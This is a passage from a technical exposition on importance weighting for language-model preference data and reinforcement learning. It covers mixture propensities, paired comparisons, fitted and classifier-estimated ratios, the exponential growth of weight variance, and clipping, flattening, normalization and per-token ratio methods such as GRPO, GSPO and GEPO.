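If the target model generated 10% of the data, no weight can exceed 10. If a similar model generated that 10% instead, a response's weight can't exceed ten times the ratio of the target's probability for that response to the similar model's. A developer can therefore limit the weights by collecting some comparisons of responses from the current model.

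Small errors in the estimated shares have little effect. If every estimated share is between half and twice its true value, the estimated mixture probability is also between half and twice its true value. However, the shares must apply to the given prompt. If one model answered most of the coding prompts and another answered most of the rest, a single set of overall shares is wrong for both groups.

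A developer must also average the models' probabilities for whole responses, not for each token. Suppose model 1 always writes "yes please" and model 2 always writes "no thanks", but model 2 would always write "thanks" after "yes". An equal mixture of the two models never produces "yes thanks". Averaging token by token gives that response a probability of 25%, because it describes a system that can switch models in the middle of a response.

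The main practical obstacle is that the balanced method needs every model's probability for every response, including those the other models wrote. Agarwal and colleagues call this a very mild assumption, because a company controls its own logging policies and can store their code. The assumption is much stronger for preference data from outside models. A closed model's saved log-probabilities are enough to compute the naive weights for its own responses, but they don't include its probabilities for the other models' responses. Leaving that model out of the sum makes the denominator too small. It is safer to discard its responses and recalculate the remaining models' shares.

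### Pairs whose two responses come from different models

Knowing the mixture isn't always enough for comparisons, because the two responses may not be independent draws from it. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) makes the usual assumption that they are, while *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) draws the two responses in each pair from two different policies. Neither description fits datasets that always compare one model with another but shuffle the order of the responses. Each position then contains a mixture, and the model that wrote the first response determines which model wrote the second.

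In the running example, suppose two models, a and b, each produced half of the data, so that their average is the $\mu$ used so far.

| Response | Model a | Model b | Average ($\mu$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Every pair contains one response from each model, in random order. Only model b writes C, so C's opponent always comes from model a and is never another C. The opponent is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. C therefore wins $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.3=0.70$ of its recorded comparisons, although it would win only 0.59 against independent draws from $\mu$. The recorded win rates of A and B are 0.476 and 0.407.

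Applying the correct weights for single responses to these win rates gives a total preference of 0.567, while the true value is 0.527. This error of 0.040 is larger than the 0.027 error from ignoring the difference between $\mu$ and $\pi$.

The remedy is to weight the pair as a unit. Let $\nu$ be the comparison policy, the one that should supply the second response. The joint weight is

$$w(x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\nu(y_2\mid x)}{\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)},\qquad \mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\sum_{j,k}\alpha_{jk}\,m_j(y_1\mid x)\,m_k(y_2\mid x),$$

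where $\alpha_{jk}$ is the share of pairs whose first response came from model $j$ and second from model $k$. To estimate the total preference, $\nu$ is $\mu$. To train a reward model on pairs that resemble the target policy's own output, $\nu$ is $\pi$. The denominator splits into two separate probabilities only if the models in the two positions were chosen independently, and that can't happen if the dataset never compares a model with itself.

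In the example, the pair with C first and A second has probability $\tfrac12\times0.4\times0.8=0.16$, whereas independent draws would produce it with probability 0.10. Its joint weight is $0.5\times0.5/0.16$, or about 1.56.

Even the joint weight gives only 0.477 for the total preference, because C is never compared with another C. The missing amount is $0.5\times0.2\times0.5=0.05$. The analyst can add it here, since a response compared with its own copy wins half the time by definition. For two different responses that were never compared, the result would be unknown, so overlap must hold for pairs as well as for single responses.

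The denominator also depends on how developers select pairs. If they generate eight responses and compare only the two that look most different, $\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)$ includes the probability that this rule picks those two. If a label only records which model wrote each response, as in *Olmo 3*, weighting cannot turn it into a judgment of the text.

### Fitting a substitute for the original model

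When nobody can score the responses with the original model, developers usually fit a language model to the responses and use that instead. Xu and colleagues recommend using the true policy if it is known, then a well-trained public model if one exists, and otherwise fine-tuning a model on the dataset. To fine-tune one, the developer trains a model to predict the responses from their prompts, then uses its probability for each response as the denominator. One fitted model can stand in for a mixture of original models, because the opening words of a response often reveal which model wrote it, and the fitted model can adjust its later predictions to match.

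The developer must train it on both responses in each pair. A model fine-tuned on the preferred responses alone, like the substitute reference policy in DPO, is the wrong denominator for a weight. If both responses are independent draws from $\mu$, the preferred one has the distribution

$$\mu^+(y\mid x)=2\,\mu(y\mid x)\,q(x,y),$$

where $q(x,y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a draw from $\mu$. In the running example, this gives 0.500 for A, 0.264 for B and 0.236 for C. Using these as propensities to estimate the total preference gives

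$$\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{2\,\mu(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)}\,q(x,y)=\frac12\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\frac12.$$

The win rates cancel, so the estimate is 0.5 for every target policy, however good or bad. More data would not help.

A model fitted to all the responses will still have small errors, which multiply over the length of the text. If its probability is 1% too low at each of 300 tokens, the weight is about 20 times too large. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a bound on the resulting bias that grows exponentially with the number of steps, and gives an example in which the bias grows that fast. In the example, the original policy acts at random, the target policy always takes the same action, and the estimated probabilities are slightly too low all along the path to the rewarded state. Errors in different directions can partly cancel, but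 they may not.

Overfitting causes the opposite error. A model that memorizes the dataset gives each recorded response a probability close to 1, although the original model might have generated many others. The denominators are then too large, so the weights are too small.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adopts this limit deliberately. When the original policy is unknown, its RePO_det variant treats each response as the output of a deterministic policy, which requires no log-probabilities or shared tokenizer. The researchers used RePO_det to train Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B on preference data from Qwen models, and compared their accuracy on math problems with that of models trained with DPO. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the approximation, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

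In an ordinary importance weight, the same approximation would replace the denominator with 1, so the weight would be just $\pi(y\mid x)$. Short responses would then get much larger weights than long ones. With typical token probabilities of 0.6, a 20-token response has a probability of about $4\times10^{-5}$, and a 100-token response has a probability of about $7\times10^{-23}$. Ackermann and colleagues show that weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO that also omits the denominator, corrects the shift properly only if the original policy was uniform.

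### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A developer can also avoid estimating $\mu$ altogether. A classifier can learn the weight directly from examples. The developer generates responses from the target policy for the same prompts, mixes them with an equal number of recorded responses, and trains a classifier to predict which group each response belongs to. If $c(x,y)$ is the ideal classifier's probability that the response came from the target policy, then

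$$c(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)+\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{c(x,y)}{1-c(x,y)}.$$

In the running example, $c$ is 5/7 for C, which gives the correct weight of 2.5. The method works with closed models and different tokenizers because it needs only samples of text. For pairs, a classifier trained on both recorded pairs and pairs made from $\pi$ and $\nu$ estimates the joint weight directly, including the effect of any unknown selection rule.

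This method is less accurate when the ratio is large. A true weight of one million requires a classifier output of 0.999999. If the output is 0.99999, the weight falls to about 100,000. The classifier would need far more than a few thousand examples of each kind to tell these two values apart. With few examples, it may also separate the groups perfectly using a formatting quirk, which sends the estimated weights toward zero or infinity.

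Ackermann and colleagues mention a technique that bounds the ratio by dividing by a mixture of the old and new distributions instead of the old one alone. With an equal mixture, the new weight is $2c(x,y)$, which can't exceed 2. This introduces bias, because the recorded data did not come from that mixture. In the running example, C's weight falls from 2.5 to 1.43, and the estimated value of $\pi$ falls from 0.527 to 0.443 unless the analyst rescales the weights.

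### When an estimated probability beats the true one

So far, estimation has been a second choice for when the true probability is unavailable. In some problems, though, estimated propensities give more accurate results than the true ones. Suppose a sample of ten responses in the running example happens to contain six A, three B and one C, when the expected numbers are five, three and two. Suppose also that the analyst observes each response's average reward without noise. The true weights give

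$$\frac{6\times0.4\times0.50+3\times1\times0.44+1\times2.5\times0.59}{10}\approx0.40.$$

This is well below the correct 0.527, because C is underrepresented. Using the observed frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as propensities instead raises C's weight to 5, lowers A's to 1/3, and gives an estimate of exactly 0.527. The estimated weights correct for chance variation in the sample as well as for the difference between the policies.

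In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) tested this idea on problems with many steps, including a small grid world and two simulated robots. In the grid world, weights with estimated propensities had lower mean squared error than weights with the true ones. The benefit depended on using the same data for both the propensities and the final estimate. Propensities estimated from a separate dataset gave less accurate results than the true ones, and adding the separate data to the original data also reduced accuracy. A separate dataset has its own sampling errors, so it can't correct those in the data being analyzed.

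The results varied more when they fitted neural networks to the robot data. The network with the lowest error on held-out data improved the estimates for both robots, but the improvement was not statistically significant for one. For the other, a smaller network with a higher held-out error reduced the mean squared error by about a further 25%. The estimates usually started too high during training, because the network gave the recorded actions low probabilities, and became too low as it fitted those actions more closely. The researchers found no rule for stopping training at the best point.

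*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains where the improvement comes from. In a one-step problem, weighting by observed frequencies is algebraically the same as a doubly robust estimate whose reward model is the average observed reward of each action. The frequencies add information about rewards that the true propensities don't contain. A doubly robust estimator with a correct reward model therefore has little left to gain from using observed frequencies, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its large-sample variance does not change.

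They also show that the improvement can come with a bias in small samples. Their bound on the remaining error contains the factor

$$\frac{C^{2T}}{n^{3/2}},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of recorded sequences and $C$ is the largest ratio between the two policies at any one step. For text, each token is a step. Suppose the ratio never exceeds 1.1, and each response has 100 tokens. Then $C^{2T}$ is about 190 million. For a dataset the size of the Reddit summarization comparisons, with 64,832 records, $n^{3/2}$ is about 17 million. The bound is then too loose to promise anything, even before its other terms, one of which grows as the smallest token probability shrinks. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, but this theory gives no reason to expect an improvement.

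The counting example suggests the same doubt. Counting worked there because all three responses appeared in the sample. If C had not appeared, the estimate would have been 0.232. A text dataset misses almost every possible response, and if it has one response per prompt, the observed frequency of that response is 1, as in the memorizing model. A fitted language model avoids this only by generalizing across prompts, which moves its probabilities away from the observed frequencies that produced the improvement.

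Neither paper tests language models, so the question remains open for text. The two goals of estimation also require using the data differently. To correct sampling accidents, Hanna and colleagues need to fit the propensities and evaluate on the same records. Xu and colleagues' guarantees for their doubly robust estimator assume that the fitted policy and preference model are independent of the records being evaluated. Developers with only one dataset can meet that condition by fitting the models on one part and evaluating on another, then swapping the parts. This protects against overfitting but loses the correction for sampling accidents that made estimated propensities attractive.

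## Why sequence-level weights explode, and what clipping, flattening and normalizing do

Even with exact propensities, the weights may be useless. A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token,

$$w(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Small differences between two models at each token compound into weights that span many orders of magnitude, and a handful of responses then decide the estimate.

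### How the variance grows with length

With $n$ responses from $\mu$, the weighted average of a quantity $f$ has variance

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_\mu[w^2f^2]-\big(\mathbb E_\pi[f]\big)^2\Big).$$

Since the weights always average 1, their second moment $\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$ measures how spread out they are. For one token, the second moment is $1+\chi^2_t$, where $\chi^2_t=\mathbb E_\mu[(r_t-1)^2]$ is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions for that token. As Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show, the second moments multiply if the token ratios are independent:

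$$\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1+\chi^2_t\big).$$

A divergence of 0.05 is modest. It is roughly the divergence when the old model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the new one gives them 61% and 39%. At 0.05 per token, $\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$ is about 131 for a response of 100 tokens and about $4\times10^{10}$ for one of 500. Even if the tokens aren't independent, these figures are lower bounds as long as the divergence is at least 0.05 after every possible prefix. In real text the divergence varies more, because both models give many tokens a probability near 1, and those tokens add almost nothing.

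The effective sample size converts this spread into a number of unweighted samples:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]}.$$

In the running example, $\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]$ is 1.63, so ten responses have an effective sample size of about six. With 100-token responses and a divergence of 0.05 per token, the second moment is 131.5, and 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of 76. The weight of a preference pair is the product of two response weights, so its second moment is $131.5^2$, or about 17,300, and 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of 0.58. Computing $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ from the data can't give 0.58, because the formula with sums never falls below 1.

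The logarithm of a weight is a sum over tokens, so in long responses it is often roughly normal. Suppose it has variance $s^2$ under $\mu$. Its mean must then be $-s^2/2$, since otherwise the weights would not average 1. Under $\pi$ the mean is $+s^2/2$, which is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\mu$, and the second moment of the weights is $e^{s^2}$. The effective share of the sample is therefore

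$$\frac{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n}=e^{-s^2}=e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}.$$

At a KL divergence of 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the share is $4.5\times10^{-5}$, so it takes about 22,000 responses from $\mu$ to match one from $\pi$. For pairs, the exponent doubles and the share is about $2\times10^{-9}$. For single responses, the median weight is 0.007, and half of the total weight belongs to responses with weights above 148, which $\mu$ produces about once in 1,300 attempts. Until the sample includes some of these, the estimate mostly reflects responses that are not representative of $\pi$.

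### How many samples are enough

Variance can exaggerate the amount of data needed, because extremely rare weights may dominate the variance without affecting most samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure accuracy by the average absolute error instead. They prove that a sample of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)}$ is both necessary and sufficient when $\log w$ stays close to its mean under $\pi$. If $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$ for some $t\ge0$, the average error is at most

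$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_\pi\big(\log w>\mathrm{KL}+t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under $\pi$. If $n$ is well below $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, even the average of the weights themselves will probably fall far short of 1.

One of their examples amounts to a text of 100 tokens with two possible tokens at each position. The old model picks each with equal probability, and the new model picks the first token 70% of the time. Here $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 3,700, while the second moment of the weights is about 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ never exceeds the second moment and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. It describes a case with finite KL divergence but infinite mean squared error.

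For log-normal weights, $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the square root of the second moment, so the 500-token response with a second moment of $4\times10^{10}$ has a threshold of about 200,000 samples. The threshold is much smaller than the second moment, but it still grows exponentially with length, and for pairs of such responses it is $4\times10^{10}$.

The theorem describes how the required sample size grows, but it is a poor guide to how many responses a particular dataset needs. With log-normal weights and a KL divergence of 5, the variance formula gives about 2.2 million responses to estimate a constant to within 0.1. The bound above guarantees the same average error only with about ten billion. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

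They also show why the usual convergence check fails. Analysts often estimate the variance from the same weighted sample and stop when it is small. In the two-token example, the estimated standard deviation stays fairly small at sample sizes up to a million, even when the estimate is badly wrong, because the large weights that would reveal the problem haven't appeared yet. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, and consider the sample large enough if that share, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 0.01.

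Their own counterexample shows that this check can fail. Suppose $\mu$ chooses evenly among a very large number of responses, while $\pi$ writes one particular response slightly more than half the time and chooses evenly among the rest. A moderate sample from $\mu$ will probably miss that response. Every weight in the sample is then about 0.5, so the largest weight's share of the total is tiny even though the sample misses about half of $\pi$'s output. Checking the average weight is simpler and catches this case, because the average is about 0.5 when it should be about 1.

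*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) bases another version of the effective sample size on the KL divergence, dividing $n$ by the exponential of the divergence between the normalized weights and equal weights. For ten responses in the running example's expected proportions, this gives 7.6, against 6.1 by the usual formula. But a divergence computed this way can't exceed $\log n$, which is 9.2 for 10,000 records, however far apart the policies are. With language models, a developer who can score text under $\mu$ can estimate the KL divergence more directly, by generating responses from $\pi$ and taking an unweighted average of $\log w$ over them.

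### Clipping, flattening and mixture weights

These remedies replace $w$ with a less extreme function of $w$. With each one, the weighted data represent a distribution between $\mu$ and $\pi$, and collecting more data under the same setting does not bring that distribution closer to $\pi$. The table gives the result for the running example after rescaling the weights to average 1.

| Weights | Distribution over A, B, C | Estimated value | Effective share of sample |
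|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.500 | 100% |
| Mixture, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.509 | 87% |
| Flattened, $\eta=0.5$ | 0.34, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.511 | 87% |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.22, 0.33, 0.44 | 0.520 | 69% |
| Exact | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.527 | 61% |

**Clipping** replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w,M)$ for some cap $M$. This replaces the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of each response with the smaller of $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $M\mu(y\mid x)$. If any weight exceeds the cap, the new values add up to less than 1, so an average of positive rewards is too low without rescaling. In the running example, a cap of 2 gives 0.468, while the true value is 0.527.

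A larger gap between the policies makes the choice of cap much harder. With log-normal weights and a KL divergence of 5, a cap of 10 reduces the second moment from 22,000 to 1.7, but the weights then average 0.30, so the estimate loses 70% of $\pi$'s probability. A cap of 1,000 preserves 81% of it but leaves a second moment of about 199. Discarding responses with weights above 10, instead of capping them, raises the loss to 80% and removes the responses most characteristic of $\pi$.

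Some implementations also raise small weights to a minimum value. This does little to reduce the variance, because weights below 1 don't cause it, and it adds bias by giving more weight to responses that $\pi$ no longer generates.

Clipping does less harm in a doubly robust estimate, where the weights multiply only the reward model's residuals. If the reward model predicts 0.50 for every response in the running example, the doubly robust estimate with a cap of 2 is 0.518. Its error is 0.009, compared with 0.059 for clipped weighting alone. For reward-model training, Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest possible weight. Lowering the cap therefore tightens the bound but moves the target away from $\pi$.

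**Flattening** raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Ackermann and colleagues trace it to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Because

$$\mu(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}=\pi(y\mid x)^{\eta}\,\mu(y\mid x)^{1-\eta},$$

the flattened data describe a geometric blend of the two policies. For log-normal weights, the blend's KL divergence from $\mu$ is $\eta^2$ times that of $\pi$, and the effective share of the sample is $e^{-2\eta^2\mathrm{KL}}$. With $\eta=0.5$ and a KL divergence of 5, the share rises from 0.0045% to 8.2%, but the blend is only 1.25 nats from $\mu$. For pairs, the share is 0.67%.

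Flattened weights also average less than 1, and the average differs between prompts. With $\eta=0.5$, it is about 0.78 where the policies are 1 nat apart and 0.29 where they are 5 nats apart. The prompts on which the policy has changed most therefore count least in a training loss, which is the opposite of what the correction is meant to do. Clipping has a similar effect. Rescaling the weights over the whole dataset fixes the overall average but not the imbalance between prompts.

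**Mixture weights** divide by a blend of the old and new probabilities. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) defines the ratio for a mixing proportion $\alpha$, which in terms of the ordinary weight is

$$w_\alpha=\frac{\pi}{\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\mu}=\frac{w}{\alpha w+1-\alpha}\le\frac1\alpha.$$

This works like a soft cap. With $\alpha=0.1$, ordinary weights of 2.5, 1,000 and 1,000,000 become 2.2, 9.91 and 9.9999. Unlike clipping, it keeps the weights in order, though the largest become nearly equal. The estimate is biased unless a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from $\pi$.

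### Normalizing over a dataset or within a prompt

Self-normalization leaves the relative weights alone and divides by their total:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_if_i}{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Normalizing helps most when chance has left an important response underrepresented. In the earlier sample of six A, three B and one C, the true weights gave an estimate of 0.40. They added up to 7.9 instead of 10, and dividing by 7.9 gives 0.506, much closer to 0.527. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, point out two further advantages that ordinary weighting lacks. The estimate always lies within the range of the observed values, and adding a constant to every value shifts the estimate by exactly that constant.

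Self-normalization introduces a bias that vanishes as the sample grows, and it doesn't remove the exponential growth with length. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the standard large-sample result that if $f$ stays within $\delta$ of its mean, the variance is at most about $\delta^2\,\mathbb E_\mu[w^2]/n$. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ threshold also applies to self-normalized estimates. For sample sizes below the threshold, they construct a quantity whose self-normalized estimate is almost always 1 although its true value can be close to 0. When one weight dominates, the estimate is the value recorded for that response.

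Statisticians call the sum of weights a *control variate*, a quantity with a known average that helps to correct an estimate. Self-normalization divides by this sum, but an estimator can also add or subtract a control variate. Doubly robust estimation is additive, as *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) explains. In policy training, dividing by the sum of the weights is equivalent to subtracting a constant baseline from the reward. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that additive corrections are better, but self-normalization remains popular because it has no parameters to tune.

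A self-normalized estimate from few samples describes a policy closer to $\mu$ than the intended policy $\pi$. If someone draws $N$ responses from $\mu$ and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, the self-normalized estimate on average describes exactly the distribution of the picked response. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that this distribution's KL divergence from $\mu$ can't exceed either that of $\pi$ or $\log N$, even if the weights are unbounded. The $\log N$ limit may be harmless for a large dataset, but developers sometimes normalize within each prompt, where $N$ is the number of responses to that prompt. With eight responses, the limit is 2.1 nats.

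Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this bias, because each prompt contributes an estimate with the same small $N$. If every prompt had the running example's probabilities and two responses from $\mu$, normalizing within prompts would give 0.507 even with unlimited prompts. In a preference dataset with one pair per prompt, normalizing within prompts divides each pair's weight by itself, so every weight becomes 1 and the correction is lost.

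A related method keeps a separate numerator for each response but gives all the responses to a prompt the same denominator. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GEPO*, use

$$w_{\mathrm{group}}(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_j\mu(y_j\mid x)^2\big/\sum_j\mu(y_j\mid x)},$$

where $j$ runs over the responses in the group. One very small $\mu(y\mid x)$ can no longer make the weight enormous. They prove that the reduction in variance is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ minus a constant, and they acknowledge that the weight is biased. The bias has a simple form. Within a prompt, a response's relative weight depends only on $\pi(y\mid x)$, and since the data already come from $\mu$, the weighted data describe a distribution proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\mu(y\mid x)$. In the running example that makes A and C equally common, although $\pi$ writes C two and a half times as often.

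### When training changes the weights

So far the target policy has been fixed. If developers train $\pi$ on a weighted loss, every update changes the weights, and this may lower the estimated loss even if the policy has not improved. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting*.

The example has $k$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, both numbered from 1 to $k$. The correct output has the same number as the input and a loss of $-2$, while any other output has a loss of $-1$. The old policy chose outputs uniformly, so every propensity is $1/k$. If each logged input appears only once, a policy can learn to repeat the logged output for every input. Each weight is then $k$, and the estimated loss is $-k$ or lower, whether the logged outputs were right or wrong. With 100 outputs, the estimate is $-100$ or lower, while the best policy's true loss is $-2$.

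Adding 2 to every loss should not change which policy is best. The losses become 0 for a correct output and 1 for any other, so small weights now lower the estimated loss. A policy that chooses only outputs that never occur in the log reduces every weight to zero and gets an estimated loss of zero, the same as a perfect policy. Swaminathan and Joachims found propensity overfitting in every dataset they examined.

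Preference losses of the form $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$ are always positive, so the danger is that the policy avoids the data. For a pair loss $\ell$ and pair weight $w$, the gradient is

$$\nabla(w\ell)=w\,\nabla\ell+w\,\ell\,\nabla\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

Gradient descent on the second term makes both responses less likely, including the one people preferred. Developers therefore *detach* the weight, so the training program treats it as a constant and drops the second term. The first term then fits the preference labels on pairs that resemble the policy's current output.

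With unlimited data, the second term would be a legitimate part of minimizing the average loss over the policy's own pairs. But a policy can also lower that average by generating pairs that are easy to rank, so developers have a reason to drop the term even when overfitting isn't a concern. A separate reward model avoids this problem because its parameters don't appear in the weights.

Self-normalization is another defense. If a policy makes all the logged responses less likely by the same factor, the factor cancels and the estimated loss doesn't change. Swaminathan and Joachims also recommend watching the average weight, which should stay near 1. Their self-normalized training method consistently outperformed the version with ordinary weights on multi-label classification. Self-normalization reduces overfitting but doesn't prevent all of it, since a policy can still favor the few logged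 responses with the lowest losses.

### Length-normalized and per-token ratios

Reinforcement learning for language models also needs weights, on a smaller scale. Training makes several updates on each batch of responses the model generates, so the current policy soon differs from the one that generated them. Each response has an *advantage* $A$, which measures how much higher its reward is than expected. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant of PPO, samples a group of responses for each prompt. It computes $A$ by subtracting the group's average reward, which includes the response itself, from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

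PPO and GRPO avoid the product over tokens by weighting each token with its own ratio $r_t$. The objective for one token is

$$\min\!\big(r_tA,\;\mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ limits $r_t$ to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. This kind of clipping mainly limits how far an update can move the policy. Once a good token's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, the objective is flat and that token stops contributing to the gradient. For a bad token whose ratio is already high, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the weight has no upper limit.

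The per-token ratio corrects for the difference between the old and new models in choosing the current token, but not in producing the text before it. Suppose the old model begins half of its answers with "yes" and half with "no", while the new one begins 90% with "yes", and both continue in the same way after either word. Every ratio after the first word is then 1, so training gives the continuations of "no" as much weight as those of "yes", although the new model begins only 10% of its answers with "no".

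Correcting the prefix requires the product of all the ratios up to the current token. Zhang, Ye and colleagues call this the cumulative ratio and prove that it gives an unbiased gradient when every token has its own advantage. The cumulative ratio leaves out the later tokens' ratios, which average 1 and only add variance. At a divergence of 0.05 per token, the cumulative ratio at token 100 of a 500-token response has a variance of about 131, against $4\times10^{10}$ for the full product. The variance still grows exponentially with token position, but it is much lower for early tokens.

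The proof doesn't fully cover their training method, which gives every token the advantage of the whole response. That advantage also depends on later tokens, which the old policy generated. They also clip the ratio. Under their independence assumption, the variance of its logarithm grows in proportion to the token's position, so a fixed range would clip late tokens much more often than early ones. They therefore widen the range, on the logarithmic scale, with the square root of the position.

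Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), introduced in 2025, gives every token in a response the same weight. As *HISPO* (2026) sets out, this weight is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and the algorithm clips whole responses instead of single tokens:

$$s(x,y)=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t\right)^{1/T}=w(x,y)^{1/T}.$$

Taking the mean keeps the ratios for long and short responses on a similar scale. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a variant that keeps this value but passes the gradient through each token's probability, so tokens can have different advantages.

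GSPO's weight is the full weight flattened with $\eta=1/T$. If the full weight of a 100-token response is 1,000, GSPO's is 1.07. For a 500-token response with the same full weight, it is 1.01. The weighted data therefore describe a policy almost identical to the old one, and *ReSPO* (2026) points out that this effect gets stronger as responses get longer. It also shows that responses with the same average log-ratio get the same weight, whatever their length. If that average is 0.1, the full weights are about 7.4 for a 20-token response and $5\times10^8$ for a 200-token one, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.11. The ratio does very little to correct for the shift between policies, but it is useful for detecting when a response's token probabilities have changed too much on average, which is how the clipping uses it.

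### Measurements from reinforcement learning

Per-token weighting approximates full-response weighting well when the policies are very close. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the two agree only to first order, which means replacing the product of the ratios with $1+\sum_t(r_t-1)$. For a 100-token response, if every ratio is 1.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. If every ratio is 1.05, the product is 131 and the approximation is 6.

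*GEPO* tests the approximation with old data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained the open language model Qwen3-8B on math problems, using responses that other computers generated and sent over a network. The responses could come from a version of the model up to 64 updates old. The scores below are averages over four math benchmarks, and the model scored 54.1 before this training.

| Method | No delay | Delayed data, best | Delayed data, last |
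|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (per-token ratio) | 61.8 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| GSPO (length-normalized ratio) | 60.5 | 58.4 | 46.4 |
| GEPO (shared denominator) | 65.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |

With delayed data, GSPO reached a higher peak than GRPO but finished below the untrained model, while GRPO improved only slightly and remained stable. Weights close to 1 therefore didn't keep GSPO stable. GEPO did best both with and without delay, but its lead without delay can't come from a better correction for old data. When the old and new policies are the same, the correct weight for every response is 1, yet GEPO still gives more weight to likelier responses. Some of its advantage must come from this change in the objective or from the method's other effects.

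The policies can differ even before the first update. Developers usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both use the same parameters, but differences in rounding and in the order of operations give slightly different token probabilities. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through.

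Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured this mismatch. Let $k$ be the training engine's probability $p$ for a token divided by the inference engine's probability. They show that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ (here not the clipping range) is the difference between the log-odds that the two engines give the token. The same difference matters far more for an uncertain token. If $e^\varepsilon=10$, the weight is 1.09 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 9.1 for one with $p=0.1$.

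In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^\varepsilon$ averaged 7.07, but its square averaged 9.2 million. Multiplying by $1-p$ removed most of this spread, lowering the average to 0.16 and the average square to 22.9. Even so, the error bound for the exactly corrected gradient was more than twenty times the variance bound for the uncorrected one. These figures are for single tokens under models with identical parameters. One such token would multiply the weight of an entire response.

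Yu and colleagues therefore cap $k$ at $1+\lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model is confident about. A fixed cap mostly affects uncertain tokens, even when the engines differ just as much on confident ones. Across three mixture-of-experts models, the new cap had the highest average score on five math benchmarks among the methods they compared, and every positive $\lambda$ they tried beat training without a correction. Raising small weights reduced accuracy, as expected from the variance argument. They detach $k$ but not the ratio that accounts for updates since the responses were generated, because the reward changes the policy through that ratio.

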